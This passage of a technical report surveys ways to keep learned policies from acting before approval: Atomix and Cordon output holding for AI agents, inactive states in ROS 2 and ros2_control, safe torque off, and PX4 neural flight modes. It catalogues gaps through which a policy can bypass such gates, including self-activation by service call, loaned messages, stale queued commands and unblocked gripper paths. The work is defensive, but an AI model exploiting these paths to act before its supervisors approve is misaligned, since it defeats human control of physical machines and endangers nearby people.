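Several designs from 2026 combine holding and compensation. Atomix places an adapter in front of each of an agent's tools that declares whether the tool's effects are reversible. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then e-mails a confirmation. The bookings go out immediately, because Atomix can cancel them. It holds the e-mail, and the agent receives only a notice that the message is queued. When the task is complete, Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive, repeats the version check and releases the e-mail. If a step fails, it cancels the bookings in reverse order and deletes the unsent e-mail.

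Atomix was tested with a real mail and web endpoint on 500 tasks that were made to fail, 100 for each of five reasons, including a tool error, a timeout and an outdated reading. It let out no messages from the failed tasks, while compensation alone leaked 400, and restoring a checkpoint and trying again leaked 200. All the methods delivered the 500 messages that were supposed to go out. Two older techniques that also hold messages until commit leaked none either, so the benefit comes from holding in general. Atomix's advantage over them was that it needed less code per tool.

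Holding back output helped less with recovery from errors. When 30 percent of tool calls failed at random in a simulated shop, agents with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while agents using checkpoints with retries completed 16. The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods rather than testing commercial products.

The result also depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the e-mail tool, 300 of the 500 messages leaked. Such mistakes are likely in practice, given how often Waghmare and Sufi's two sets of reversibility ratings disagreed.

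Atomix controls when an effect is released, but relies on an optional, user-written check to determine whether it should be. Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, focuses on that second decision. In their main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes it and prepares a message to the team. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon holds the message and traces where its content came from before releasing anything. It stopped all 45 of the risky tasks the researchers constructed, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time. On two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

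Some tasks cause both systems to fail. If a transaction contains two irreversible messages to different services, Atomix sends them one after the other, and the first stands even if the second fails. This can be avoided only if the services support a joint procedure such as two-phase commit, in which every service commits to a change before any of them makes it. An agent that has to ask a supplier for a price before it can place an order has the same problem as the arm on its rail. No answer can arrive while the question is held in the queue. The agent has to close the transaction to send the question, so the question goes out before anyone can check the order that depends on the answer.

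## The inactive state of ROS 2 nodes

ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a widely used set of libraries and tools for building robot software. It runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux and carries messages between the robot's programs.

A component in ROS 2 is called a *node*. Nodes publish messages on named channels called *topics*, and every node that subscribes to a topic receives its messages. A *service* works more like a function call, with a request and a reply. When a message or request arrives, or a timer runs out, the node runs a *callback*, a function written to handle that event. In the factory, the policy could be one node that subscribes to camera images and publishes joint commands. The arm driver would be another node, which subscribes to the commands and writes them to the motor drives.

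### The managed-node state machine

An ordinary node starts working as soon as it exists. Biggs and Foote proposed managed nodes so that launch software could confirm that all components had come up correctly before any of them started work. A managed node has four primary states:

- *Unconfigured*: the node exists but has no stored state.
- *Inactive*: the node has its configuration but does no processing.
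- *Active*: the node reads data, answers requests and produces output.
- *Finalized*: the node has shut down or failed, and stays in memory so that engineers can examine it before its destruction.

There are also six transition states: Configuring, Activating, Deactivating, CleaningUp, ShuttingDown and ErrorProcessing. In each, the node runs a callback whose result determines the next primary state.

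The configure callback does one-time setup, such as reserving memory, reading parameters and creating publishers and subscriptions. The factory's policy would load its weights here. The activate callback does final preparation and can acquire resources the node needs only while active, such as access to hardware. It should be quick, so slow hardware initialization belongs in the configure callback. Deactivation reverses what activation did.

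An arm driver that opens the hardware only on activation has no connection to the motor drives while it is inactive, so it cannot move the arm, whatever messages it receives. The ROS 2 design allows this but does not require it, and motor drivers differ in how much they switch off in the inactive state.

If the configure callback reports a failure, the node returns to Unconfigured. If the activate callback does not succeed, the node enters ErrorProcessing, where another callback tries to clean up. The node then returns to Unconfigured if the clean-up succeeds and moves to Finalized if it fails. A policy node that recovers from an error therefore has to load its weights again. In the factory, an error at six in the morning would make the node load the file that the update server swapped in at 2:20, even if the node had kept the approved weights in memory all night.

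### Who may activate a node

A managed node leaves a primary state only when an outside supervisor requests it or when an error occurs in the Active state. In Nav2, a navigation package for mobile robots, a lifecycle manager sends these requests to the nodes. Biggs and Foote also allow a node to manage itself but discourage this because it interferes with outside supervision.

In some packages, however, nodes activate themselves by default. One example is `robot_localization`, whose nodes estimate a robot's position from its sensors. According to ROS's *Lifecycle Node Support*, these nodes configure and activate themselves at start-up unless the operator sets `autostart` to false.

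The forum thread *All Nodes as Lifecycle Nodes* explains some of the appeal of automatic activation. One participant's company had stopped using managed nodes where possible because the services that configure and activate them were unreliable. Another had rewritten a laser scanner driver to remove the states, because the driver did nothing without a manager and the manager often failed to start it. Automatic activation does little harm for a position estimator, but it lets a learned policy act before its checks pass, so the launch files, which can trigger it, also need inspection.

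The activation request is also an ordinary service call. Unless the operator has turned on ROS 2's optional security features, any program on the robot's network can send it, including the process that runs the policy.

### What an inactive node can still do

According to the design, an inactive node gets no execution time to read topics, process data or respond to requests. Requests to it fail immediately, and messages wait unread for as long as the topic's settings allow.

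This would help contain the policy but make the checks less relevant, because a policy that never receives a camera image cannot compute a command from one. Its author could run the model on stored images in the configure callback, much as an ARINC 653 partition can during initialization, but that would give the supervisor no information about how the model handles the live camera.

The C++ library, `rclcpp`, implements only part of this. ROS's *Class LifecycleNode* shows that a managed node's `create_publisher` function returns a lifecycle publisher, while `create_subscription` returns an ordinary subscription by default. The lifecycle publisher sends nothing while inactive. ROS's *Changelog for package rclcpp_lifecycle* lists a 2018 change that added a warning for attempts to publish in that state, and a January 2022 change that made publishers switch state automatically with their node.

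Teckel (2018), in *Ros2*, a question on the ROS help forum, reported that a managed node ran its subscription callback while it was still unconfigured. In the small test program, another node published a true-or-false value every second. Teckel's workaround was a flag that the managed node sets on activation and clears on deactivation. The callback checks the flag before it processes a message.

Services and timers have the same gap. In ROS's own demonstration, a managed node creates a publisher and a timer during configuration, and its deactivate callback stops only the publisher. The timer can keep firing, but the deactivated publisher doesn't send any messages.

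This partial implementation has one benefit for the factory. The inactive policy node still receives live images and computes commands, but the lifecycle publisher discards them. If the node logs each command before trying to publish it, the supervisor gets an open-loop test that would be impossible if the design were fully implemented.

However, the lifecycle publisher blocks only messages sent on topics. If the arm driver is already active and offers an `open_gripper` service, the inactive policy node can still call it from its image callback, which leaves the same gap as the factory's forgotten gripper connection.

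### Attempts to gate subscriptions

In 2023, Elroy Air, a cargo drone developer, moved all its ground software to managed nodes to make start-up and shutdown more predictable. In its forum post *Lifecycle node improvements*, the company noted that only publishers responded to a node's state, and offered code to make subscriptions and timers respond too.

The subscription code was simple. As carmiac (2023), in *Add lifecycle subscriber to lifecycle nodes*, proposed it, the subscription checks whether it is active when a message arrives and otherwise returns without running the callback. Reviewers pointed out that by then the subscription has already taken the message out of the queue, so the message is lost. They saw two possible designs:

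- The subscription holds messages that arrive before activation and delivers them afterwards.
- The subscription discards those messages and delivers only new ones.

The design article suggests that an inactive node should hold incoming messages, since it leaves their retention to the topic's settings, but the proposed code discarded them. One reviewer also objected that the code saved little computing time, because each message had already passed through the network and the ROS software before the check. The reviewers were willing to accept the code as a first step and leave holding messages for later, but it was never merged.

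*Add LifecycleSubscription* (Amronos, 2024) revived the proposal and added a test. One reviewer thought the problem was far from trivial and asked for a document describing the expected behaviour for each relevant combination of delivery settings and node states. The proposal was still open in July 2026, when another contributor found that some messages could get past the new check.

This happened because ROS 2 handles ordinary, loaned and serialized messages in separate functions, and the new class had added its check only to the function for ordinary messages. A *loaned* message sits in memory that the middleware lends to the publisher, which avoids copying the data. A *serialized* message arrives as raw bytes. The contributor wrote a program that sent numbers as loaned messages, and the subscriber received them regardless of its state. With loaned messages turned off, the check worked.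 A test that used only ordinary messages would therefore have passed, and an engineer could later let messages bypass the check just by changing a performance setting.

*Design discussion*, an early 2026 thread on Open Robotics' forum, described the goal as interfaces that are "discoverable" but "not serviceable". Tools and other nodes should be able to see an inactive node's topics and services, for example to confirm that everything is connected, but none of the node's callbacks should run. Publishers are easy to control because they can block outgoing messages. *Actions*, longer tasks that one node requests from another, can reject a request and notify the sender. But a topic subscription cannot request a message again later, and a service has no standard reply for "not active yet".

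Participants in the thread considered two places for the gate. The client library could leave messages in the middleware's queue until activation, or the middleware could have a paused state for subscriptions. One participant had already built something similar at a higher level, with special publishers, subscriptions and services that the node switches on and off as it changes state. In that system, publishing while inactive raises an error, and service calls are rejected. The participant warned that most applications eventually need to process some data in every state. The supervisor has to list each such exception as another path past the gate.

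Nav2, where the problem had shown up, also introduced its own classes for subscriptions, services and actions in its version for Lyrical, the 2026 release of ROS 2. Its nodes now create all their connections through these classes. According to the migration guide, the classes avoid repeated code and let developers make later changes, such as adding tracing, in one place. A gate that blocks callbacks while a node is inactive could be added there too, but using the classes does not by itself show that an inactive node's callbacks are blocked.

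The standard library has not fixed this either. The changelog for ROS's managed-node package, *rclcpp_lifecycle*, runs to version 32.0.4 for Lyrical and 33.2.0 for Rolling, the development version, and lists no lifecycle subscription, service or timer. The package description still calls the implementation a prototype, although the package is also declared to meet the project's highest quality level. Engineers who use managed nodes today should assume that a node's callbacks can run before activation, unless a test on that robot shows otherwise.

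### Old commands after activation

Holding messages for an inactive node creates its own hazard. *Design discussion* notes that several messages may be in the node's queue when it is activated, and that it may immediately run a callback for each. If the messages are motor commands, the robot carries out instructions sent before the node was activated.

Suppose the factory uses the arm driver as the gate, and the driver does not read messages while inactive, as intended in the design article. The policy node is active and publishes ten commands a second, each to move the arm 1 cm towards the tray. The technician lets it run for ten minutes, examines a log of the commands and pauses the policy at 2:10. By then the policy has published 6,000 commands.

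The number of commands that remain depends on the *history depth*, the number of recent messages that a queue keeps. Nav2's standard setting is 10, so the driver's queue would hold the last ten commands. When the technician activates the driver at six, its callback runs ten times within a few milliseconds and tells the arm to move 10 cm. The policy computed those commands nearly four hours earlier, from images of an arm that was not moving.

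With a history depth of 1, the arm would move 1 cm, and with a depth of 100, it would move 1 metre. If each command gave a target position instead of a distance, the depth would matter less, because each new target replaces the previous one. The arm would still move toward a position that the policy chose at 2:10.

A second setting, *durability*, controls whether a subscription receives messages published before it started. With *volatile* durability, it misses them. If the publisher and subscription both use *transient local* durability, the publisher keeps its most recent messages and sends them to subscriptions that join later. This is useful for data such as a map, which a node may publish only once.

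The table gives the number of old commands that the driver would carry out at six, with a history depth of 10 on both sides and the paused policy node still running:

| What the driver does before activation | Volatile | Transient local |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribes and leaves commands in the queue | 10 | 10 |
| Subscribes and discards each command as it arrives | 0 | 0 |
| Does not subscribe until activation | 0 | 10 |

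A driver that waits to subscribe cannot receive anything in the meantime, but with transient local durability, the publisher delivers its stored commands as soon as the driver subscribes. Discarding incoming messages works for commands under both durability settings, but it would also discard a map that the publisher sends only once.

One participant in *Design discussion* had built a separate system that discards every message that arrives before activation, except on transient local topics, where it keeps the last message and delivers it when the node becomes active. That is the right behaviour for a map, but on a command topic it would deliver one old command, so command topics should be volatile.

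If the policy node attaches to each command the capture time of the image it used, the driver can also reject any command based on an image more than, say, 200 milliseconds old. This works with any history depth or durability setting, as long as the two computers' clocks agree. The forwarder needs the same check when its gate opens.

The policy node's input queue needs similar care. If the queue holds ten camera images when the node becomes active, the policy computes ten commands in a row from old views of the scene. The node's publisher is active by then, so it sends all ten. Checking when each command left the node would not catch the problem, because the commands themselves are new. The check has to use the capture time of the image behind each command.

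With the ordinary subscriptions in the current release, there is usually no such backlog because callbacks run as messages arrive. The driver can still cause unwanted movement on activation if its callback adds each movement to a stored target. Even if the driver connects to the motors only at six, as the design allows, the stored target could by then be 60 metres away, the sum of the 6,000 commands. A position limit would reject that value, but the total from a shorter test might fall within the limit.

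### A learned policy behind a flag

MoveIt, a motion planning framework for ROS 2, includes a base class for running learned policies on a robot. The class, in Fagan's *policy.py* (2023), is meant for policies that take camera images and send movement commands. Developers extend it with code for a particular model.

The class sets a policy up in this order:

1. It sets a flag, `_is_active`, to false.
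2. It creates a service called `activate_policy`, which another program can use to turn the flag on or off.
3. It subscribes to the cameras and registers a function called `forward`, which runs the model whenever a matching set of images arrives.
4. It creates the publisher for movement commands.

The policy starts inactive and waits for a service call, which resembles the managed-node design. But the class extends an ordinary node, so its publisher works immediately, and the base class never checks the `_is_active` flag. The developer has to check it in `forward`. Otherwise, the policy can start moving the robot as soon as images arrive, even though `_is_active` is still false.

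The inactive state is self-restraint, because the same code runs the policy and controls whether its commands are sent. But at least ordinary code handles the waiting rather than the model, as in an ARINC 653 partition that waits for approval. Teckel's 2018 workaround has the same strengths and weaknesses.

The position of the check in `forward` also affects what the supervisor can examine before activation. If the check is at the start, the model doesn't run until activation, so there are no commands to examine. If it is just before the line that publishes a command, the model can process live images and the developer can log the results for the supervisor, but the node would still make any service call that comes earlier in `forward`.

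The activation service in Fagan's code returns "false" even when activation succeeds. The success field in its reply is false by default, and the code changes the activation flag without updating that field. A supervisor that relies on this field would treat the policy as inactive when it could already move the arm. Other code in the same process can also change the flag without using the service.

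A developer could keep the class but move the gate into a separate forwarder like the factory's. The policy would publish to a private topic that only the forwarding node reads, and the robot's network permissions should prevent the policy from publishing directly to the arm's command topic.

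## Cutting commands and power to robot motors

On many ROS 2 robots, commands reach the joints through ros2_control, a framework that connects motion controllers to the drivers for specific motors. The factory could build its arm driver on ros2_control.

A *controller* in ros2_control is usually conventional code, such as a program that moves the joints along a planned path. A learned policy sends its output to such a controller. *ros2_control in MoveIt Pro*, PickNik's guide to its commercial robot software, describes a controller that follows a stream of joint speeds and names learned policies as a use for it. Controllers exchange numbers with the *hardware component*, the driver for the arm, through shared memory. A *state interface* holds a measurement, such as a joint's position, and a *command interface* holds a target. A program called the controller manager repeats a loop, by default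 100 times a second. It reads the measurements, runs the active controllers to compute new targets, and writes the targets to the hardware.

### What inactive hardware does with commands

Hardware components have the same main states as managed nodes, but here the states concern the link to the motors:

- *Unconfigured*: the driver is in memory but does not communicate with the hardware.
- *Inactive*: communication is running, and controllers can read the measurements.
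- *Active*: the power circuits are on, the brakes are off, and commands should go to the hardware.
- *Finalized*: the driver is ready for unloading.

The inactive state seems suited to checking a policy, since the sensors work and the arm should not move, but ros2_control's *Lifecycle of a Hardware Component* is inconsistent about whether command interfaces are available in this state. It defines them as unavailable, but a note under the definition says that, for now, all of them are available, the framework writes to them, and each driver decides whether to use or skip the commands. ROS's *Class ActuatorInterface* lists them as available.

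Suppose a technician makes an arm inactive when the last command to one joint was a speed of 5 degrees per second. One manufacturer's driver ignores the stored command, and the joint stays where it is. Another's sends the command again in every cycle, so the joint keeps turning if the motors still have power. Both drivers comply with the documentation, so the technician has to test the arm's driver by sending a small command on each interface.

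The ros2_control developers plan to block position, velocity, acceleration and effort commands on inactive hardware while still allowing commands that cause no movement, according to the project's *Todo List*. The design draft, *Movement/Safety-critical interfaces*, was still open in October 2025. A suction gripper often has its own on-off command, which the rule would not block because it is none of those four types, so an inactive arm could still drop a bracket.

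According to ros2_control's *Controller Manager*, the controller manager activates each component immediately at start-up unless the configuration file lists it as unconfigured or inactive. If an engineer forgets to list the arm, its brakes may release before any checks begin.

### A controller that outlives its hardware

Sometimes a driver has to make its own hardware inactive, for instance after the arm's built-in protection has stopped it. Since October 2022, a read or write error has stopped the controllers involved, according to ROS's *Changelog for package controller_manager* (2025). A year later the developers added a milder signal, DEACTIVATE, which ROS's *Changelog for package hardware_interface* (2025) lists as change 884. A driver that returned it became inactive without reporting an error, but the controllers kept running.

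fmauch, in *Deactivate command_interfaces when hardware_interface goes inactive*, described the result in issue 2318. A controller that follows trajectories stays active and keeps its stored target, although its commands no longer reach the robot, and the robot's real pose can drift away from that target.

For example, the controller may be holding a joint at 40 degrees when the hardware deactivates itself. A technician then frees a jammed bracket by hand and leaves the joint at 10 degrees. When the hardware becomes active again, the first command is still 40 degrees. To follow it, the joint would have to move 30 degrees in one 10-millisecond cycle, or 3,000 degrees per second. No ordinary arm can do that, but the joint will move as fast as it can unless the drive limits or rejects the command.

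An age limit would not catch this command, because the controller writes it again every cycle. Before releasing the brakes, the driver has to either compare the target with the measured position or set the target to that position.

Blocking every command to inactive hardware would not work either. As fmauch noted, some command interfaces clear faults or switch the motors back on, and without them the robot could not recover.

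In June 2025, the ros2_control project merged a fix from MarqRazz (2025), *Deactivate controllers with command interfaces to hardware on DEACTIVATE*, that stops controllers when the hardware they command deactivates itself. Another change, released in July 2025, prevents anyone from activating a controller on inactive hardware. Two settings described in the project's *Humble to Jazzy* can bring back the old behaviour. Both default to safe values, and the developers intend to remove them, but until then an engineer has to check them on every robot.

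These changes restrict which controllers may write a target. They don't determine what a driver does with a target already in memory, and the development documentation still includes the note about inactive hardware. The test on the actual arm is therefore still necessary.

Some defaults that affect the checks also differ between releases. The controller manager can keep commands within the limits in the robot's description. The development version does this by default, but Jazzy, an older release that the project still supports, does not, according to the Jazzy edition of ros2_control's *Controller Manager*. A policy that behaved well with the limits on could therefore run without them on another arm that uses a different release.

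### Removing torque

Everything described so far depends on the robot's software working correctly. Industrial machines also have safety functions that act on the motor drive itself.

The most common way to cut power to a robot's motors is *safe torque off* (STO), a function defined in IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for safety functions in electric drives. A drive produces torque by switching its output transistors in a timed pattern. STO blocks the switching signals, usually through two separate channels so that a single fault cannot disable it. The drive's electronics and the joint sensors can stay on.

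With Safe Torque Off (STO) active, the policy can run on live images with its whole command path connected. As with cutting motor power, a command path that someone forgot to block does no harm, as long as it leads to the same motors. STO does not stop a gripper that uses compressed air from opening.

STO also does not brake the motor, so a moving joint coasts, and it does not disconnect the voltage, so electricians cannot rely on it to protect them from shock. If two transistors fail at once in certain combinations, a permanent-magnet motor can still turn by up to 180 degrees divided by its number of pole pairs. With five pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, the joint can move by up to 0.36 degrees.

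IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- *Category 0* removes power from the actuators immediately.
- *Category 1* brakes under control and removes power once the machine has stopped.
- *Category 2* brakes under control and leaves the power on.

If the gripper is moving at 1 m/s and the drives brake it at 5 m/s², a category 1 stop takes 0.2 seconds, and the gripper travels 10 cm. In a category 0 stop, the distance depends on friction, gravity and the mechanical brakes. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because keeping the robot stopped must not depend on a powered drive working correctly.

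The on-screen stop button in PickNik's interface sends a request that the software handles at its next planning step. The company leaves the emergency stop to a physical chain of switches and relays that cuts drive power independently of the software.

### Who may restore it

Under IEC 60204-1, resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine. It only permits a separate start command. However, some drives can be set to resume as soon as the safe torque off (STO) signal clears. If a learned policy is still sending commands to such a drive when a technician resets the stop, the robot can start moving without a separate start command.

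ISO 14118 deals with *unexpected start-up*, which can endanger someone working inside a machine. It covers causes such as a control fault, a mistaken start command, the return of power after an outage, and outside forces such as gravity. Its main remedy is to disconnect the machine from its energy supply, lock the disconnecting switch, and release or restrain stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised arm. Under the US lockout rule, normally only the worker who attached a lock may remove it.

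ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the whole installation, including the gripper and the fences. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements, which are relevant to an arm that takes new policies from an update server. The standard also requires a single point of control, so while a technician has the robot under local control, no other source may start it.

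Some restarts do not require human action. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, allowed a robot to stand still under power while someone was in its workspace, with a safety function monitoring the standstill, and to resume automatically when the person left. The new edition absorbed much of this specification.

| Measure | What it removes | What may remain | What restores motion |
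|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive ros2_control component | Depends on the driver | Motor power, old targets | A program that can call the activation service |
| Safe torque off | Motor torque | Voltage, gravity, momentum | Clearing the safety signal, normally followed by a start command |
| Category 2 stop | Motion | Power and holding torque | A new start command |
| Locked disconnection | The energy supply | Stored energy, unless someone releases it | Removing the lock, reconnecting and starting |

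These rules protect people near the machine. A technician who resets the arm confirms that the cell is clear, but may know nothing about the policy that arrived at 2:20. The factory therefore needs two separate permissions before the arm can move, both the technician's for motor power and the supervisor's for this particular policy.

### When not acting is dangerous

Losing power is usually harmless for an empty arm with working brakes, but it may not be for an arm carrying a load. If a spring-applied brake takes 0.1 seconds to close, an unsupported arm can sag by up to 5 cm before the brake holds it, though gearbox friction usually reduces the drop. A suction gripper without a reserve of vacuum drops the part it is holding. ISO 10218 requires grippers to keep their hold through a loss of energy where a falling load would be a hazard.

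A walking robot has to move its joints constantly to stay upright. Cutting torque makes it fall, possibly onto someone, and freezing its joints in mid-stride can too. That is one reason to start the humanoid from the first section on a hoist, which carries its weight until it is standing. A drone has no such support in flight. If its motors stop 20 metres up, it hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 70 km/h, ignoring air resistance.

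"Not acting" can therefore mean three different conditions:

- *No power*: the motors cannot produce torque. This is safe for a braked arm and for a drone on the ground.
- *No motion*: the machine stays in place, which may take power. An arm without brakes needs torque to hold a bracket up, and a hovering drone needs a good deal of thrust.
- *No learned control*: the policy's commands have no effect, but another controller may keep the machine moving. A walking robot may need this until it can sit down, and a flying drone until it has landed.

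All three can hold a policy in a non-acting state, but only the last allows checks on a machine that has to keep moving. The last also needs a fallback controller that is already working when the policy loses control authority.

PickNik warns that deactivating a controller in ros2_control releases its command interfaces but does not command the arm to hold its position or slow to a stop. What the arm does next depends on the driver and the physical safety chain.

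Stopping the stream of commands while the controller stays active is gentler. PickNik's speed controllers brake if no new command arrives within 0.2 seconds. The factory's forwarder can therefore stop the arm by discarding commands, but an arm moving at 0.5 m/s could travel 10 cm before it starts to slow down.

### Where the gate should sit

ROS developers have not agreed on where to put a gate that can stop commands from reaching the motors. The forum thread *Proposal* offered three options: ros2_control or the driver, a managed-node wrapper around the controllers, and a device outside ROS that intercepts commands on the cable to the motors. The author was building a prototype of the third and a test suite for checking claims about such gates.

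The one participant who answered chose none of them and said instead that the tests should send commands along paths the gate's designers did not know about. Most of the failures this participant had seen involved a second path around the gate rather than a weakness in the gate itself. The participant also said the tests should establish whether each component blocks commands or lets them through when it fails, and should repeat the measurements under heavy load, since a limit that holds at 10 commands a second may not hold at 200.

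The wrapper does worst on the first of these tests because another program can bypass it and send commands straight to a controller or driver. A gate in ros2_control catches more, and it can brake the arm smoothly because it has access to the joint positions and to which controller is active. But its checks run in the same loop as the controllers. PickNik points out that if this loop stalls, the checks stall too, so something outside the loop has to detect the failure.

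A device on the motor cable keeps working when the robot's computer crashes, and it covers every program that uses the cable. It would not cover a gripper on a separate wire. It also receives only motor commands, so it cannot determine which version of the policy produced them unless the supervisor sends that information.

In the thread *Additional levels in DiagnosticStatus*, one developer argued that ROS inevitably becomes part of the safety system of any robot it controls, because some robots have to act to stay safe. Another disagreed, citing independent control of motor power, embedded controllers with watchdog timers (which react when a program stops responding) and simple emergency-stop switches. The second developer added that certifying software for safety is a huge undertaking.

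The second position fits the bracket-picking arm, which a relay can make safe. A flying drone supports the first position, because its safe state is a controlled landing, which some software has to carry out.

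## Neural-network flight modes in the PX4 autopilot

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones. It runs on a flight controller, a small circuit board that reads the sensors and drives the motors, and it flies the drone in one of several *modes*. In Position mode, for example, conventional controllers hold the drone in place until the pilot moves a stick. A part of PX4 called the *commander* determines which mode applies and whether the drone may *arm*, meaning its motors may spin.

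Two experimental modules, mc_nn_control and RAPTOR, add flight modes in which a neural network commands the motors. The conventional modes remain available, so the pilot can take off in one of them, switch to the network in the air and switch back later. Until the pilot switches to the network, the drone flies in a conventional mode and the network has no control.

*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) describes flying a 1.2 kg drone with mc_nn_control, in which a neural network replaces PX4's whole control chain, from target position to motor commands. Normally, a series of controllers turns the target position into a speed, the speed into a tilt and the tilt into a rotation, and an allocation step then divides the work among the motors. The network takes 15 numbers describing the drone's state and returns four motor commands.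 Developers compile it into the firmware, and one pass through the control loop takes 138 microseconds, about 9 percent of the time between sensor updates.

The researchers armed the drone and took off in Position mode, switched to the network in mid-air, flew a square, and switched back to Position mode to land. The flight path was close to the one in simulation. The motor commands differed more, probably because the simulator had inaccurate values for how quickly the motors respond.

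### Registering a mode

Both modules obtain their modes through an interface that PX4 designed for programs on a separate computer. A contributor to an April developer call held by PX4 (2026) believed that these two were the only modules to use it from inside the flight controller. According to PX4's *Neural Network Module*, mc_nn_control registers as follows:

1. A start-up script launches the module at boot if a certain parameter is 1, which is the default.
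2. The module publishes a request to register a flight mode and an arming check.
3. PX4 replies whether the registration succeeded and assigns a number to the mode and another to the check.
4. The module lists which of PX4's own controllers should run alongside its mode. It turns off the allocation step, because the network commands the motors directly.
5. PX4 sends an arming-check request. The module must answer it, or PX4 flags the mode as unresponsive. The answer lists what the mode needs, such as an estimate of the drone's position.
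6. The module watches PX4's status messages. When the number of the current mode equals its own, it runs the network and publishes motor commands.

PX4's *ArmingCheckReply (UORB message)* defines the format of the answer in step 5. The answer has a true-or-false field for whether the component can arm and run, and one field for each possible requirement. These requirements include estimates of rotation speed, tilt, altitude and position, an uploaded mission, a home position and a working manual controller. PX4 repeats the request regularly, even in flight, so the answer stays current after take-off.

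If a declared requirement is unmet, the consequence depends on what the drone is doing:

- On the ground with the neural mode selected, the commander refuses to arm.
- In flight in another mode, it refuses to switch to the neural mode.
- In flight in the neural mode, PX4 triggers the failsafe for the missing item, for instance the one for loss of the radio controller. The operator configures in advance what each failsafe does.

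According to PX4's guide to the interface, a failsafe also triggers if the mode crashes or stops responding. This works well when the mode runs on a separate computer, because the flight controller survives the crash and falls back to one of its own modes. The neural modules run on the flight controller itself, and PX4's *Flight Modes (Developers)* warns that the termination of an internal mode "may well crash the vehicle". A mistake in a module's answer to the arming check could be enough to crash the drone's software, because the answer can cause a memory fault unless the developer sets two unused fields to zero.

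A mode can also request that PX4 defer non-essential failsafes, for example to ignore a low battery until a winch has finished its work. The standard mc_nn_control module doesn't use this option. An engineer who adapts the module should leave it off, because it would let the neural-network mode delay PX4's failsafe response. Whether or not the option is used, the pilot can take back control by selecting another mode.

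### What the commander does not check

Every requirement on the list concerns the network's inputs or the state of the aircraft, not the commands the network computes. The module also declares its own requirements, so if its developer forgets to list the position estimate, the commander will allow the mode even when no estimate is available.

A controller can produce valid outputs and still fail if its commands go to the wrong motors. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained their policy with the motors in the order front-right, back-right, back-left, front-left. PX4 numbers them front-right, back-left, front-left, back-right, so the software has to rearrange the commands.

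If a developer leaves this step out, the drone rolls to the right when the policy tries to tip the nose down. The policy raises its second and third outputs, which are meant for the two back motors, but PX4 sends them to the back-left and front-left motors, so the left side rises. Each correction then goes to the wrong motors, and the drone probably crashes within a second or so. This happens even though the position estimate is valid, the module responds to every request and all four commands are within their limits.

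### Motor commands from an unselected mode

Containment requires that the network's commands have no effect while another mode is flying the drone. In step 6, the module itself compares the mode numbers to determine whether to publish. The PX4 documentation doesn't describe any external block on motor commands from a module whose mode is not selected. An engineer should therefore assume that PX4 relies on the module not to publish, unless a test on the installed firmware shows otherwise.

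If a bug made mc_nn_control publish during a flight in Position mode, PX4's allocation step would also be publishing to the same topic, and the motors could receive commands from both. Refusing to select the neural mode would not prevent this, because it only keeps the mode number from changing.

This arrangement resembles the activation flag in MoveIt's policy class, but has the advantage that mc_nn_control's standard code checks the mode before it publishes. To test whether anything outside the module blocks its commands, an engineer can remove the propellers, arm the drone in a conventional mode and run a modified module that continuously publishes a recognizable motor command. On the ground, keeping the drone disarmed is a stronger barrier because it covers every mode, although it still relies on software, unlike safe torque off.

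PX4's interface also lets a mode move a servo unrelated to flight, such as a parcel release, independently of the mode's flight commands, so this path needs to be checked as well as the motors.

### New weights under the same name

RAPTOR is harder to approve than mc_nn_control because its weights can change without new firmware. PX4's *RAPTOR* describes how the module loads the weights from the flight controller's SD card and how a developer can upload a newly trained network over the drone's data link. The module is due in PX4 1.18.

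After a restart, the new network appears under the old mode name. PX4 identifies a mode by a stored hash of its name and gives it the same slot, so the pilot's switch will select whichever network is on the card. A checksum of the firmware would detect a change to mc_nn_control's weights but not to RAPTOR's, so an approval would have to specify the exact weight file as well as the firmware.

### A policy that adapts in flight

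RAPTOR's behaviour also depends on the aircraft's recent flight. Eschmann and colleagues wanted one policy that could fly almost any quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, without retuning. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a teacher policy for each, then trained one student policy to imitate all the teachers. The student received no information about which quadrotor it was flying, so it had to infer this from how the aircraft responded.

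The student has only 2,084 parameters. Its memory is a *hidden state*, a list of 16 numbers that it updates as it flies:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = g(h_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here $o_t$ is the observed position, orientation, speed and rotation, $a_t$ contains the four motor commands, and $f$ and $g$ are fixed after training. If strong thrust produces little acceleration, the hidden state changes and later commands become stronger. In simulation, a linear function of the hidden state predicted the quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio, accounting for about 95 percent of the variation.

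The hidden state resets to zeros at activation, which helps after a ground test. While the drone is disarmed, the policy's commands produce no movement, so the hidden state could come to represent an extremely heavy aircraft. If that state carried over into flight, the policy might command far too much thrust.

The reset also limits what a ground test can cover. From a zero state, with the same observation and the same previous command, the network should compute the same first command every time. A supervisor can compare that command with a reference value, which would expose a damaged or wrong weight file. Later commands depend on how the aircraft responds to earlier ones, and it doesn't respond on the ground. A recording of an earlier flight would supply realistic observations, but only for an open-loop test.

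Checks on the ground can also miss a timing fault. On some of the smaller quadrotors, the policy made the aircraft bob slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues suspected that late speed measurements were the cause, and they reproduced the motion in simulation with a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds. This delay doesn't show on the ground, because the speed stays at zero and a late measurement is the same as a current one. The commander would also accept the late measurement, as long as the estimate counted as valid.

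### Flights on ten quadrotors

The strongest evidence about RAPTOR comes from closed-loop tests on real aircraft. Eschmann and colleagues flew the same policy on ten quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg, with four kinds of flight-control software. One quadrotor had a flexible frame, although all the aircraft simulated in training were rigid.

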